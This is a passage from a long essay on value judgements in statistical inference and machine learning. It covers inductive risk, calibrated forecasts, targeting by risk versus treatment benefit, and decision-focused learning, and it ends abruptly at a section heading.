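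Isaac Levi instead defended acceptance, arguing in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960) and a later paper that scientists can accept hypotheses by inquiry's own standards, such as simplicity and explanatory power, without weighing practical consequences. This view suits research that has no known use yet, and it is close to what Tukey wanted. A shared standard stops each scientist from deciding how much evidence to require based on personal views about a particular drug, but it doesn't help a regulator who needs a stricter one. Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that the usual significance levels had become established "without any rigid theoretical justification", so Levi's defenders have to explain where the standards come from.

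Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, gives the best reason to doubt Jeffrey's reply, because her example concerns a judgement that scientists make before they assign any probability. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, or none, for two years, then killed them and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different cancer rates. A pathologist who calls doubtful slides healthy makes dioxin look safer, which may lead to weak regulation, while one who calls them cancerous may cause needless regulation. An industry-sponsored re-examination in the 1990s made dioxin look less potent and helped to weaken Maine's water-quality standards.

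Douglas has two objections to having the pathologists report how unsure they are and leave the rest to others. The practical one is that scientists often do not know how unreliable their data are. Epidemiologists, for instance, rely on death certificates, which are particularly unreliable for soft-tissue sarcoma, and nobody knows the error rate well. Her other objection is a version of Rudner's. An estimate of uncertainty is itself uncertain, so someone must judge whether it is good enough, and so on without end.

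A pathologist who thinks that a slide has either a 50% or a 70% chance of showing cancer, and finds both equally plausible, can report 60%. Further layers of doubt average out in the same way. The practical answer is better, because somebody has to stop checking at some point, and when to stop depends on what is at stake. But deciding how much care to take is different from deciding which conclusion to favour. A pathologist who cares about public health can look at every slide twice without calling more of them cancerous. The pathologist cannot avoid favouring one conclusion when the slide is unclear and the report has to say "tumour" or "no tumour".

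So Jeffrey's reply works only where scientists can report degrees of confidence at every stage and nobody has to sort doubtful cases into fixed categories. Scientists who advise governments may be less able to do this than Jeffrey supposed. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that they have to make value judgements for pragmatic reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

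### Who chooses the threshold, the loss and the label

The dispute has since moved to machine learning, where engineers make many such choices before a model produces any output. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) considers models that sort people into two classes, such as patients with and without cancer. Karaca argues that the available data never single out one model, so modellers need social values to decide how much weight to give each of the two kinds of error during training. The people who later decide whether to adopt the model have to weigh those errors again, and may do so differently.

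Jeffrey's reply deals well with the threshold, since a model that outputs a probability leaves each clinic free to apply its own.

The loss is a harder case. Take the clinic where a missed harm has a decision loss of 19 and an unnecessary treatment a decision loss of 1, and suppose the modeller trains on squared error but gives patients who come to harm 19 times the weight. For a patient whose true probability of harm is p, the average penalty is then smallest at

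q = 19p / (19p + 1 − p).

A patient whose true probability of harm is 0.05, the clinic's threshold, gets an output of 0.50. The clinic can treat everyone above 0.50 and decide correctly, but the output is no longer a probability of harm. A patient whose true probability is 0.02 gets 0.28, and a second clinic with a threshold of 0.10 would treat that patient unnecessarily if it read the output as a probability. It could recover the true probability by dividing the output's odds by 19, but only if the modeller had disclosed the weight.

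Training on an unweighted proper score avoids this problem. Some judgement remains, because a model too simple to be right about every patient will make different mistakes under different proper scores. The logarithmic score, for example, penalises confident errors much more heavily than squared error does.

Reporting probabilities does not solve the problem of choosing a label. If a hospital's records show admissions but not harm, a model can accurately estimate the probability of admission when the probability of harm is needed. The modeller has to decide what counts as harm, and therefore what matters about a patient's future, before any probability can be calculated, much as Douglas's pathologists had to classify their slides.

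Some philosophers conclude that machine learning cannot be free of values even in principle. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* examines Johnson's argument for this conclusion. Any inference from limited data needs assumptions that the data cannot supply, and Johnson denies that these can be neatly divided into those that serve truth and those that serve social aims. For example, Johnson describes a sleeping drug whose trials ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. Treating the male body as standard looked like a simplification, but as a result women took doses that were too high.

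Sterkenburg thinks that part of this argument is too quick, since textbooks give reasons for preferring one algorithm to another that appear to concern only how well it learns. But he accepts the conclusion, because putting those reasons into practice always brings in other values. He also borrows a distinction between values that cause a choice and values that are reasons for it. In the causal sense, every deployed model is value-laden, because somebody wanted to build it. Calling a model value-laden is more interesting when a critic can name a choice and the value that was a reason for it. On that test, the label of a risk score and the threshold of a yes-or-no classifier are clearly value-laden, while an unweighted proper score is much less so.

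### One forecast for many users

The modern case for separation rests largely on calibration. Weather forecasters don't know who will use their forecasts, and the developer of a medical model may sell it to hospitals with different budgets. If the predictions are calibrated, each user can safely act on them as if they were exactly right. Some researchers would extend the idea to AI predictors that developers train without regard to the consequences of their answers.

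Of the patients with a calibrated forecast of 0.06, 6% will come to harm without treatment. The clinic with a threshold of 0.05 should treat them, and a clinic whose treatment costs twice as much should not. Each clinic can work this out from the forecast alone. More generally, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, start from the fact that the average outcome among cases with forecast v is also v. If the user cares about average payoff, the best action for v is therefore the best action for all those cases, and no other rule based on the forecast alone does better.

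This guarantee concerns how to use a forecast, and does not show that a calibrated forecast is the one to choose. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One always forecasts 50% and is perfectly calibrated. The other forecasts 0% or 100% on 99 days in a hundred and is right on all of them. On the remaining days it is slightly miscalibrated, forecasting 49% when the true rate is 51%, or 51% when the true rate is 49%.

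For example, a market trader might pay 1 to cover the stall for a day and lose 2 if it rains on an uncovered stall. With the constant forecast, the trader loses 1,000 on average over 1,000 days, whether the stall is always covered or never. With the miscalibrated forecaster, the trader covers the stall on the 495 days with a forecast of 100% and the five with 51%. Leaving it uncovered on the five days with 49% adds an average loss of 5.1, for a total of 505.1. Correcting the miscalibration would save another 0.2. Feng and colleagues state that the miscalibrated forecaster is at least as good as the constant one in every decision problem, whatever the payoffs.

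One proposal is to compare two forecasters by their "informativeness gap", the largest payoff advantage that one has over the other across all decision problems of a standard size. A provider can estimate this gap from past forecasts and outcomes without knowing anyone's actual payoffs, so it can stop using calibration as the only test and still keep inference separate from decisions.

A more serious limit is that sometimes neither forecaster is better for everybody, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose 30% of patients will come to harm. One model identifies a tenth of patients as certain to come to harm and gives the rest a 22% risk. Another identifies 40% as certain to be safe and gives the rest a 50% risk. A clinic that treats patients above a 10% risk does better with the second model, which spares the safe patients needless treatment. A clinic with a 60% threshold does better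 with the first, because the second would lead it to treat nobody. A developer who can offer only one of these models must favour one clinic.

### Acting on a partly calibrated forecast

Full calibration is hard to achieve when there are many possible outcomes. According to Kiyani and colleagues, the data needed to calibrate a forecaster without making it less accurate grow exponentially with the number of outcome dimensions. For a cautious user who has only a weaker guarantee, they look for the decision rule with the best average payoff in the worst case that the guarantee allows.

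Many developers correct their forecasts only in bins, checking, for example, that forecasts between 0 and 0.10 are right on average without checking each value. A cautious user should then ignore differences within the bin and act on its average. If the average is 0.06, the clinic with a threshold of 0.05 should treat a patient with a forecast of 0.04, because nothing guarantees that this patient is safer than the others in the bin. This rule loses information if the forecasts rank patients well within the bin, so a user with good evidence that they do might reasonably be less cautious.

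A user with some influence over the forecaster should ask for decision calibration. To check it, the user groups cases by the action each forecast would prompt, then compares the average forecast with the average outcome in each group. The clinic needs only two checks, one on patients with forecasts below 0.05 and one on those above. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the forecasts pass, the cautious rule is to trust them. Errors may remain within each group, but the guarantee gives the user no way to exploit them.

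One forecaster can pass the checks of several users at once, and then all of them can trust it. But somebody must list the decisions in advance, and a clinic whose threshold is not on the list has no such assurance. Inference is still partly separate from decisions, because all users receive the same forecast, but the forecaster has to be designed around their thresholds.

Even when neither guarantee is available, training a common type of model on squared error leaves its forecasts uncorrelated with their errors, and a user may be able to rely on that. Kiyani and colleagues derived a cautious rule from this property and tested it on deciding how many staff to provide for a bicycle-hire scheme and how much to invest in Californian housing. On ordinary test data, the cautious rule earned slightly less than trusting the forecasts, 0.463 against 0.474 for the bicycles and 0.207 against 0.216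 for the housing. When they altered the outcomes to do the most harm to a user who trusted the forecasts, while keeping forecasts and errors uncorrelated, the cautious rule earned more, 0.412 against 0.393 for the bicycles and 0.166 against 0.155 for the housing. The protection is worth the loss of 2% to 4% in ordinary conditions only if the user thinks such a change is likely enough.

### Research systems with the wrong objective

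Even if training ignores the consequences of errors for users, a system may not find the truths its builders are looking for. In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, Boge argues that the objective researchers give a system must match the ultimate aim of their research, which may be truth, knowledge or understanding. Predictive accuracy is normally a means to one of these aims, and a system can predict accurately without achieving that aim.

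Researchers sometimes knowingly accept the mismatch. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists also want to know which forces fold a protein and how it folds so quickly. But the training loss mainly measures how far the predicted atoms are from their true positions, and no part of it rewards getting the mechanism right. Boge does not find this very worrying. Knowing the structures is valuable in itself, and predicting them was always one part of the folding problem.

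AlphaFold2 may even have learned something about the mechanism. Roney and Ovchinnikov gave it decoy structures along with single sequences, so that it could not compare related proteins. Its confidence closely tracked how near each decoy was to the real structure, and they concluded that it had learned an energy function, which is lowest near the protein's natural shape.

Boge is more concerned about mismatches that researchers don't notice. Particle physicists hoped to find signs of unknown physics with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. They trained it on simulated images of familiar particle jets, the sprays of particles that follow certain decays, and expected it to reconstruct unfamiliar jets badly. Several early results were very promising. Then Finke and colleagues trained the network on the supposed anomalies instead and tested it on the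 familiar jets, and it could no longer detect anything unusual.

The images originally used as anomalies were more complex, with more bright pixels. Squared error rewarded the network mainly for reconstructing bright pixels, so once it had learned to handle complex images, it could reconstruct the simpler ones too. It was picking out images that were hard to reconstruct, whether or not they were new. The network was trained on an ordinary prediction loss, undistorted by any user's costs. The physicists had taken poor reconstruction as a sign of novelty, and the results gave them little reason to doubt this until someone swapped the images.

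## The view that decisions need the effects of acting

The clinic in the earlier examples could decide from a forecast alone because its treatment always prevented the harm. Most real treatments prevent only some of the harm and help some patients more than others, so even a perfect forecast of what will happen without treatment does not tell the clinic whom to treat. Liu and colleagues conclude that a decision needs the truth about what the action will change. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates this view, which many epidemiologists and economists share. Those who hold it care about results as much as Neyman did, but they think builders cannot choose a system by its results without knowing the effects of its decisions.

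### Potential outcomes

For each person, let Y(1) be the outcome if an institution acts and Y(0) the outcome if it does not. Statisticians call these potential outcomes and call their difference, Y(1) − Y(0), the treatment effect. If Y is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, an effect of −1 means acting prevents the harm.

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. If the clinic treats a patient who then stays well, it can't tell whether that patient would have stayed well anyway. Researchers therefore estimate average effects for groups. For people with characteristics x, the average effect is

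τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

A randomised trial makes this easy to interpret. Researchers assign the treatment at random, so treated and untreated people with the same characteristics differ, on average, only in their treatment. Without a trial, researchers need stronger assumptions. Liu and colleagues list the usual ones: treating one person does not affect another, every kind of person sometimes gets the treatment and sometimes does not, and the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The last assumption fails if, for example, a judge releases some defendants because of their demeanour, which is not in the records.

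Many deployed models fit the outcomes in past records, whatever the institution was doing at the time, so they do not estimate the risk without treatment. Suppose the clinic used to treat 60% of the patients whose risk without treatment was 0.10. If 4% of this group came to harm, a perfectly calibrated model of the records will forecast 0.04 for such patients. That is below the clinic's threshold of 0.05, so the clinic will stop treating them, and its expected loss on each will rise from 1 to 2. A model can also overestimate risk if the institution introduces a helpful programme after the records end. Koepke and Robinson, whom Liu and colleagues cite, use the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts that overestimate risk because they ignore recent reforms.

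### Targeting by risk and targeting by benefit

Institutions often have fewer places in a programme than people who might use them. They can give the places to the people at highest risk without help, or to the people whose risk would fall most with it. If Y is 1 for harm, targeting by risk means helping everyone for whom

E[Y(0) | X = x] > t,

and targeting by benefit means helping everyone for whom

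E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X = x] > t,

where the institution sets each cutoff t to fill the available places. Suppose there is one place and two people need it.

| Person | Risk without help | Risk with help | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Targeting by risk gives the place to A and averts 0.02 harms on average, while targeting by benefit gives it to B and averts 0.20, ten times as many. The risk forecasts of 0.80 and 0.40 are exactly right, so a more accurate risk model would not improve the decision.

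Whether the two rules conflict depends on how the benefit varies with the risk. If help removes the same fraction of everyone's risk, the people at highest risk gain most, and the rules agree. The clinic is an extreme case, because its treatment removes all the risk. But suppose help halves everyone's odds of harm, where the odds are p/(1 − p). A risk of 0.05 then falls by about 0.02, a risk of 0.50 by 0.17, and a risk of 0.95 by 0.05. The people in the middle gain most, but targeting by risk first helps the people at highest risk, who gain much less.

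### Reminding students about financial aid

The clearest field evidence comes from reminders to renew applications for US federal financial aid, which students must do every year. In 2017 and 2018 the City University of New York and the behavioural research group ideas42 texted and emailed randomly chosen community college students, reminding them to renew by the end of June. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed the results for more than 53,000 students. The reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43% in the first year and from 38% to 50% in the second.

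The researchers then asked which students the university should have reminded in 2017 if it could have reminded only half. They estimated effects with a causal forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits people into groups whose treatment effects differ as much as possible. It does this in thousands of slightly different ways and combines the results. Because students had been assigned reminders at random, the researchers could estimate how many would have filed under any rule for choosing recipients. They tested each rule on students whose data they had not used to build it.

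| Half of the students to remind | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to file without a reminder | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest effects according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects according to a simple model based on forecasts | About 75% |

Reminding the students who seemed to need it most would have worked less well than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues think this is probably because a text message seldom changes the mind of a student who is far from filing. The reminders also had less effect on students who had already dropped out.

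The most successful rule started from a forecast of each student's chance of filing without a reminder, and assumed that a reminder multiplied everyone's odds of filing by the same factor. As in the example of halved odds, this gave priority to students with middling chances of filing. The forecast was therefore very useful once the trial had shown how to use it. Before the trial, an administrator could have made a plausible case for starting with either the students least likely to file or those most likely to file. Starting with the most likely would have worked well, whereas starting with the least likely would have worked badly.

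The reminders were cheap, and the researchers found no evidence that they put anyone off filing, so a university might remind everybody. The study is more relevant to programmes with few places. Athey and colleagues cite a similar result from marketing. Ascarza found in 2018 that retention offers worked considerably worse when a company aimed them at the customers most likely to leave than when it aimed them at the customers they would influence most.

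### Blood pressure and cash transfers

A much larger claim comes from medicine. *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) combined data on 10,672 people from two trials that had randomly assigned patients to aim for a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) below either 120 or 140. It compared two policies, one giving the stricter target to everyone with a pressure of at least 130 and the other to everyone for whom a causal forest predicted any benefit. It estimated that the stricter target would reduce the three-year risk of cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, by an average of 1.65 percentage points in the first group and 9.36 points in the second.

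The second figure is implausibly large. Across the two trials, 9.3% of patients with the standard target had an event, compared with 7.7% of those with the stricter one, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. The causal forest selected 80% of patients. If the stricter target lowered their risk by an average of 9.36 points, it must have raised the risk of the other 20% by about 30 points to produce an overall difference of only 1.6. It is hard to believe that a lower blood pressure target harms a fifth of patients that much.

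Inoue and colleagues wrote that future research needs to validate the approach. Xu, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2022), in *Treatment Heterogeneity for Survival Outcomes*, had already reanalysed the same two trials using several methods. They concluded that many earlier findings that patient characteristics changed the effect of intensive treatment may be spurious. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) still presents the fivefold difference as a sign of the method's potential, but the difference is better evidence of how easily researchers can overestimate the gain from targeting by benefit.

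With cash transfers, the difficulty is partly moral. Aid programmes usually look for the poorest households, often by predicting poverty from signs such as a thatched roof, but these households may not gain the most from the money. In a trial covering 653 randomised villages in Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave rural households one-time transfers of about $1,000. According to NAISS's *Targeting impact versus deprivation* (2023), a project summary held by a Swedish research-computing body, the researchers had survey data from almost 5,000 households. They predicted each household's consumption, food security, income and assets, and separately predicted how much the transfer would improve each of these. They classed households as most deprived if their predicted outcome was below the median outcome, and as most affected if their predicted effect was above the median effect.

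Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) report in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* that choosing households by deprivation alone was unattractive under standard measures of social welfare, unless the planner had extremely redistributive preferences. They registered a plan for the comparison in 2017, which makes it less likely that they chose the analysis to suit the result. But in an earlier version of the paper, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) warned that a planner using simpler prediction models could reach different conclusions. The choice of rule for selecting households may therefore depend on the quality of the model as well as on the planner's values.

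Targeting by risk does not always do badly. Liu and colleagues examined data from Cook County, which includes Chicago, where officials recommended supervision before trial for defendants with high risk scores. Supervision seemed to reduce missed court dates somewhat more for riskier defendants, which supports the policy. It also seemed to work better for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic defendants with the same risk score. Liu and colleagues regard these results as exploratory. They also describe a study of an American programme that required unemployed people to use job services if a model predicted a long spell on benefits. The model predicted better than earlier ones in other states, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped. If the aim were to get the most benefit from the services, ranking people by such a score would do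 about as well as choosing them at random.

### A risk score for scarce housing

American cities have far too little supported housing for the homeless people who need it. The federal housing department required cities to standardise how they assessed people, so that the most vulnerable would get priority. Many adopted the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), a free questionnaire that the consultancy OrgCode developed in 2013. A caseworker spends about an hour asking a homeless person many sensitive questions about their history and risks, then uses the answers to produce a score.

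It is not entirely clear what the score measures. Raji and colleagues described it as the probability of returning to homelessness within two years without additional housing support. In a 2025 paper, largely the same researchers described it as an assessment of need and said the evidence linking it to returns to homelessness was mixed. On either description, it measures how badly a person will fare without help, not how much more that person would gain from a permanent home than from, for example, a short-term rent subsidy.

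OrgCode later announced that cities should phase out the VI-SPDAT. Liu and colleagues attribute this to evaluations that found worse outcomes for some groups, and add that the tool may fail to capture some people's full vulnerability. Those are faults in measuring need, so they do not show that targeting by benefit would have worked better. To find out, a city would have to learn how much each kind of housing helps different people, which the VI-SPDAT interview was not designed to measure.

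### Effects are harder to estimate than risks

People who defend targeting by risk often do so on practical grounds. An institution can estimate risk from ordinary records, but usually needs an experiment to estimate effects, and even then the estimates are much less precise. Suppose 1,000 similar patients have a risk of 0.10, and treatment would reduce it to 0.08. If a researcher observes all of them without treatment, the standard error of the estimated risk is about 0.009, less than a tenth of the risk. If the researcher instead treats half of them and compares the two halves, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 0.018, nearly as large as the true effect of 0.02. The estimate could therefore easily be close to zero or twice the true effect.

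Finding out who benefits most is even harder, because it requires comparing effects between groups. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million groups, most of which would contain nobody in a typical trial. Xu and colleagues point out that researchers who test one characteristic after another will find some false differences by chance and miss some real ones because the groups are small. Even with 25,167 students in the 2017 trial, the causal forest exaggerated how much the reminders' effect varied. Athey and colleagues estimate that the real differences were 63% to 79% as large as the predicted ones.

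A common compromise is to group people by predicted risk and use trial data to estimate the effect at each level of risk. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Caring for the Individual Patient* (2019) recommended this because the risk without treatment partly determines how much a treatment can achieve. If a patient's risk is 0.02, treatment cannot reduce it by more than 0.02. This approach needs far less data than estimating a separate effect for every kind of patient, and the best rule for the student reminders worked similarly. It will still miss some differences in effect. Xu and colleagues compare a young patient whose only problem is high cholesterol with an older one who has normal cholesterol but smokes and has high blood pressure. The older patient probably has the higher risk of heart disease, but the younger one may gain more from a statin, which lowers cholesterol.

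An institution may also be able to choose the right action without knowing the size of its effect. In the example of A and B, someone who estimated the two reductions as 0.10 and 0.11 would be badly wrong about both but would still give the place to B. Athey and colleagues report that Fernández-Loría and Provost showed in 2022 that choosing people by predicted outcomes can work better than choosing them by estimated effects when those estimates are noisy.

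Suppose help would reduce one person's risk from 0.50 to 0.40 and another's from 0.30 to 0.22, so the first person benefits slightly more. If each estimated effect has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, choosing the person with the larger estimate is correct only about 61% of the time. If each risk forecast has an error of 0.02, choosing the person with the higher forecast is almost always correct. The forecasts work better here, although they don't estimate the effect of help, because the person at higher risk happens to benefit more. Risk and benefit rank A and B in opposite orders, so choosing by forecast would almost always select A, while choosing by equally noisy effect estimates would correctly select B more than 99% of the time.

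This weakens the claim that a good decision needs an accurate estimate of the effect. The institution still needs to know whether people at higher risk tend to gain more, and it can't learn that from a model of risk. The student trial provided this information, and a small pilot may often be enough.

### Helping the people who are worst off

Some people would give the place to A even if they knew exactly how much each person would gain. Raji and colleagues accept that prioritising people in the greatest need can reflect an important commitment to protecting the worst-off. They object to institutions making this choice by default, without discussing its drawbacks, when they adopt a risk score that somebody else designed.

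A planner would prefer A only if they counted a harm to A as more than ten times as bad as the same harm to B. Some planners might do so, for example if A has already suffered much more. They could multiply each person's expected benefit by a weight that reflects need, then give places to the people with the highest weighted benefit. They would be considering more than the total number of harms averted, but would still need to know what the help would change for each person.

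A planner who cares most about A also has the strongest reason to find out that the programme barely helps A. A planner who targets by risk could keep sending people like A to a programme that doesn't help them, while anyone reading the records would think the neediest people were getting help. Inoue argues that doctors should look for other treatments for patients identified as having high risk and low benefit. An institution might also do better by expanding the programme than by refining how it selects people. Raji and colleagues cite recent work in which wider access improved welfare more than better predictions did.

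### When a forecast is enough

Supporters of this view accept that some decision systems do not need to estimate effects. Kleinberg and colleagues argued that someone who knows umbrellas keep people dry needs only a forecast of rain to decide whether to carry one. In general, a forecast is enough if the institution already knows how its action will change each outcome, because it can then calculate from past records how any decision would have turned out.

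The institution can meet this condition despite some uncertainty about the effect, if the effect is large. The California Policy Lab and the University of Chicago Poverty Lab used Los Angeles County public service records to predict who would become homeless, so that outreach workers could offer them money. Liu and colleagues think that prediction is enough here if the payment is extremely effective at preventing homelessness, because differences between recipients would then matter little. But a model that predicts homelessness cannot show that the payment is effective, so the institution needs other evidence for that. Similarly, the recommendation about hip and knee replacements relied on separate evidence that the riskiest patients would not gain more from surgery than others.

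This view therefore disagrees with the two earlier ones less than it first appears to. Lindley's scheme, which multiplies probabilities by utilities, can account for the effects of acting if the statistician supplies the probability of each outcome under each action. A system that evaluates models by their decisions can also account for these effects if its builders have trial data. This view rules out using a single forecast of the outcome when nobody knows how acting would change that outcome.

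### Must machine learning become causal?

Some epidemiologists go further and would limit machine learning to calculations within a causal analysis that people have designed. They worry that the patterns machine learning finds may disappear when someone acts on them. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle up will not prevent the storm. Broadbent and Grote (2022), in *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, argue that this worry justifies caution but not a ban.

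The main example is a model that DeepMind built from American veterans' medical records to predict acute kidney injury in hospital patients. The developers aimed to predict the injury accurately, not to discover its causes. They judged features by whether including them improved the predictions, and used medical knowledge mostly to remove misleading patterns. If a hospital had used the model, it would have prompted doctors to check on patients in 2.7% of cases. Checking on a patient is an intervention, and recommending it implies that it will do some good, although the model does not represent how checking would help.

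Broadbent and Grote reject several reasons for requiring causal analysis. Even if any association that survives an intervention is causal by definition, the definition does not dictate how researchers must find one. Philosophers disagree about what causation is, so science should not depend on one theory of it. Doctors already use treatments such as anaesthesia without fully understanding why they work. Banning research without causal analysis would also prevent researchers from testing the belief that such analysis is necessary, just as a rule against women running marathons would prevent anyone from testing the belief that they can't. They add that an unrestricted search might reveal new and more useful ways of classifying diseases, whereas causal analysis usually starts from existing categories.

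The argument about how researchers may search for a rule is convincing, but a hospital that wants to know whether the rule helps patients still has to compare what happens with and without it. That comparison estimates a treatment effect, even if the model that suggested the rule contains no causal assumptions.

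## Whether to fit the world first or the decision directly

A driver can take either of two routes to work. The fixed route always costs 1, counting time and tolls. The cost of the variable route depends on the weather, which the driver can check before leaving. The weather has four equally common conditions, x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, in which the variable route costs 0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 respectively. The driver should therefore take the variable route only when x is 0.

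Suppose the driver forecasts the cost of the variable route with a straight-line model. The table compares 0.33 + 0.43x, the line with the smallest squared error, to 0.5 + 0.6x.

| Condition x | Real cost | Forecast from 0.33 + 0.43x | Forecast from 0.5 + 0.6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.76 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.19 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.62 | 2.3 |
| Total squared error | | 0.36 | 1.23 |

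When x is 1, the least-squares line forecasts 0.76, so the driver takes the variable route and pays 1.2 instead of 1. The other line has more than three times the squared error, but its forecasts are always on the correct side of 1, so a driver who uses it chooses the better route every time.

Liu makes a similar comparison to introduce decision-focused learning, which fits a model directly to minimise decision loss. The older approach, estimate-then-optimise, first fits the model to the data and then chooses the best decision according to that model. Statisticians have proved a good deal about when each approach leads to better decisions.

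### A loss that is hard to minimise

The formula for decision loss comes from *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017). The least-squares line has a decision loss of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 when x is 1 and no loss otherwise, so its average loss is 0.05 per trip.

This loss is hard to minimise because computers usually fit a model through many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces the loss. If an adjustment raises the forecast for x = 1 from 0.76 to 0.80, or even to 0.95, the driver still takes the wrong route and the loss is still 0.2. The loss drops to zero only when the forecast passes 1. Liu's tutorial describes the same pattern in any problem with linear costs and a finite set of candidate decisions. The loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundaries between decisions, so its slope doesn't show which way to adjust the model.

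Researchers therefore often minimise a surrogate loss, which is easier to minimise and leads to similar decisions. Elmachtoub and Grigas derived one called SPO+. If the variable route really costs y and the forecast is ŷ, the SPO+ loss in this example is

max(0, y + 1 − 2ŷ) when y is above 1, and max(0, 2ŷ − y − 1) when y is below 1.

For the least-squares forecast of 0.76 when x is 1, the SPO+ loss is 1.2 + 1 − 1.52 = 0.68. The loss falls steadily as the forecast rises and reaches zero at 1.1, so training can now make progress through small adjustments. The line 0.5 + 0.6x has zero SPO+ loss in all four conditions, so training could end there.

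SPO+ is never smaller than the decision loss, and it is convex, so any minimum that training finds is a global one. Elmachtoub and Grigas also proved that, under mild conditions, minimising its average minimises the average decision loss. Grigas and a co-author later worked out how close to its minimum the SPO+ loss must be to guarantee a given decision loss (*Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, 2021).

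A more recent method removes from the ordinary forecasting error the part that cannot affect the decision. Suppose a manager divides a fixed budget among three projects, with a penalty for putting too much into any one. If the manager's forecasts of the three costs are too high by 3, 1 and 2, the average error of 2 does no harm, because raising every cost equally leaves the best division unchanged. Only the remaining errors of 1, −1 and 0 matter. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, proved that in smooth problems of this kind the slope of the regret is exactly the forecasting error with its harmless part removed, rescaled by how sharply the costs curve. In most of their tests, training on this quantity led to better decisions than rival methods did, and took less time. The method needs an artificial smoothing term for problems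 that are not smooth, such as choosing between two routes.

### When the model is wrong

A model is misspecified if no member of the family it belongs to matches the process that produced the data. Straight lines are misspecified for the variable route, whose cost jumps from 0 to 1.2 and then barely rises. A curve through all four points would have no squared error and lead to the right choice every time. More generally, when costs are linear, the average cost of each option in each condition is all a decision maker needs to know about the costs. Minimising squared error trains a model to predict those averages, so with a flexible enough model and plenty of data it need not conflict with good decisions.

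When the model is misspecified, decision-focused learning does at least as well as estimate-then-optimise, given enough data. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) proved this for a wide class of problems in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. With unlimited data, decision-focused learning finds the member of the model family that leads to the best decisions. Estimate-then-optimise finds the member closest to the data, which comes from the same family and so cannot lead to better decisions. In the route example, average regret is 0 for decision-focused learning and 0.05 for estimate-then-optimise.

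A common problem in this research shows more clearly what decision-focused learning does to the model. A shop buys cakes each morning for 5, sells them for 6, and throws away any left over. It loses 5 on each unsold cake but forgoes only 1 on each missed sale, so its best order is a low one, the number that demand falls below on one day in six.

Suppose the shop assumes that demand follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 and an unknown mean. Estimate-then-optimise uses the average of past demand as the mean and sets the order 9.7 below it, because under that distribution demand falls below that point one time in six. Decision-focused learning instead looks for the mean that would have led to the orders that cost the shop least on past days.

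If demand really has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best order is 85.5. Estimate-then-optimise finds the correct mean but orders 90.3 because it uses the wrong standard deviation. However much data the shop collects, it will lose an average of 1.29 a day compared with the best order. Decision-focused learning orders 85.5 because it fits a mean of 95.2, and this error in the mean exactly cancels the error in the standard deviation.

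### When the model is right

Now suppose that the standard deviation really is 10. Both methods will eventually find the true mean and order 90.3, but estimate-then-optimise gets close sooner. Elmachtoub and colleagues proved in the same 2023 paper that, with enough data and a well-specified model, regret under estimate-then-optimise is no more likely to exceed any given amount than regret under decision-focused learning. The result therefore holds whether someone worries about rare large losses or cares only about the average.

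The proof rests on the efficiency of maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The Cramér–Rao bound is a lower limit on how much an unbiased estimate varies from sample to sample, and maximum likelihood reaches it in large samples. Any other way of fitting the same model, including fitting it to the decision, will usually give parameters that vary more. Near the best decision, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the parameters, so this extra variation leads to decisions with more regret.

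In the shop, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the mean is the average of past demand. After n days, the order based on this estimate has a variance of 100/n, whereas the order chosen by decision-focused learning has a variance of about 223/n. This is because the average uses the exact demand on every day, while the order that would have cost least in the past depends mainly on how many days had demand above or below it. Decision-focused learning therefore needs about 2.2 times as many days of records to do equally well. After 100 days, the average regret is about 0.075 a day for estimate-then-optimise and 0.167 for decision-focused learning.

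These results describe only what happens as data accumulate, and they assume the average cost changes smoothly with the decision. In its basic form, the theorem also requires the model to have no more parameters than the decision has dimensions, which rules out most neural networks. Elmachtoub and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Hu and colleagues, who found that for linear costs, such as those of the two routes, estimate-then-optimise can improve much faster than decision-focused learning when the model is well specified.

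### When the model is slightly wrong

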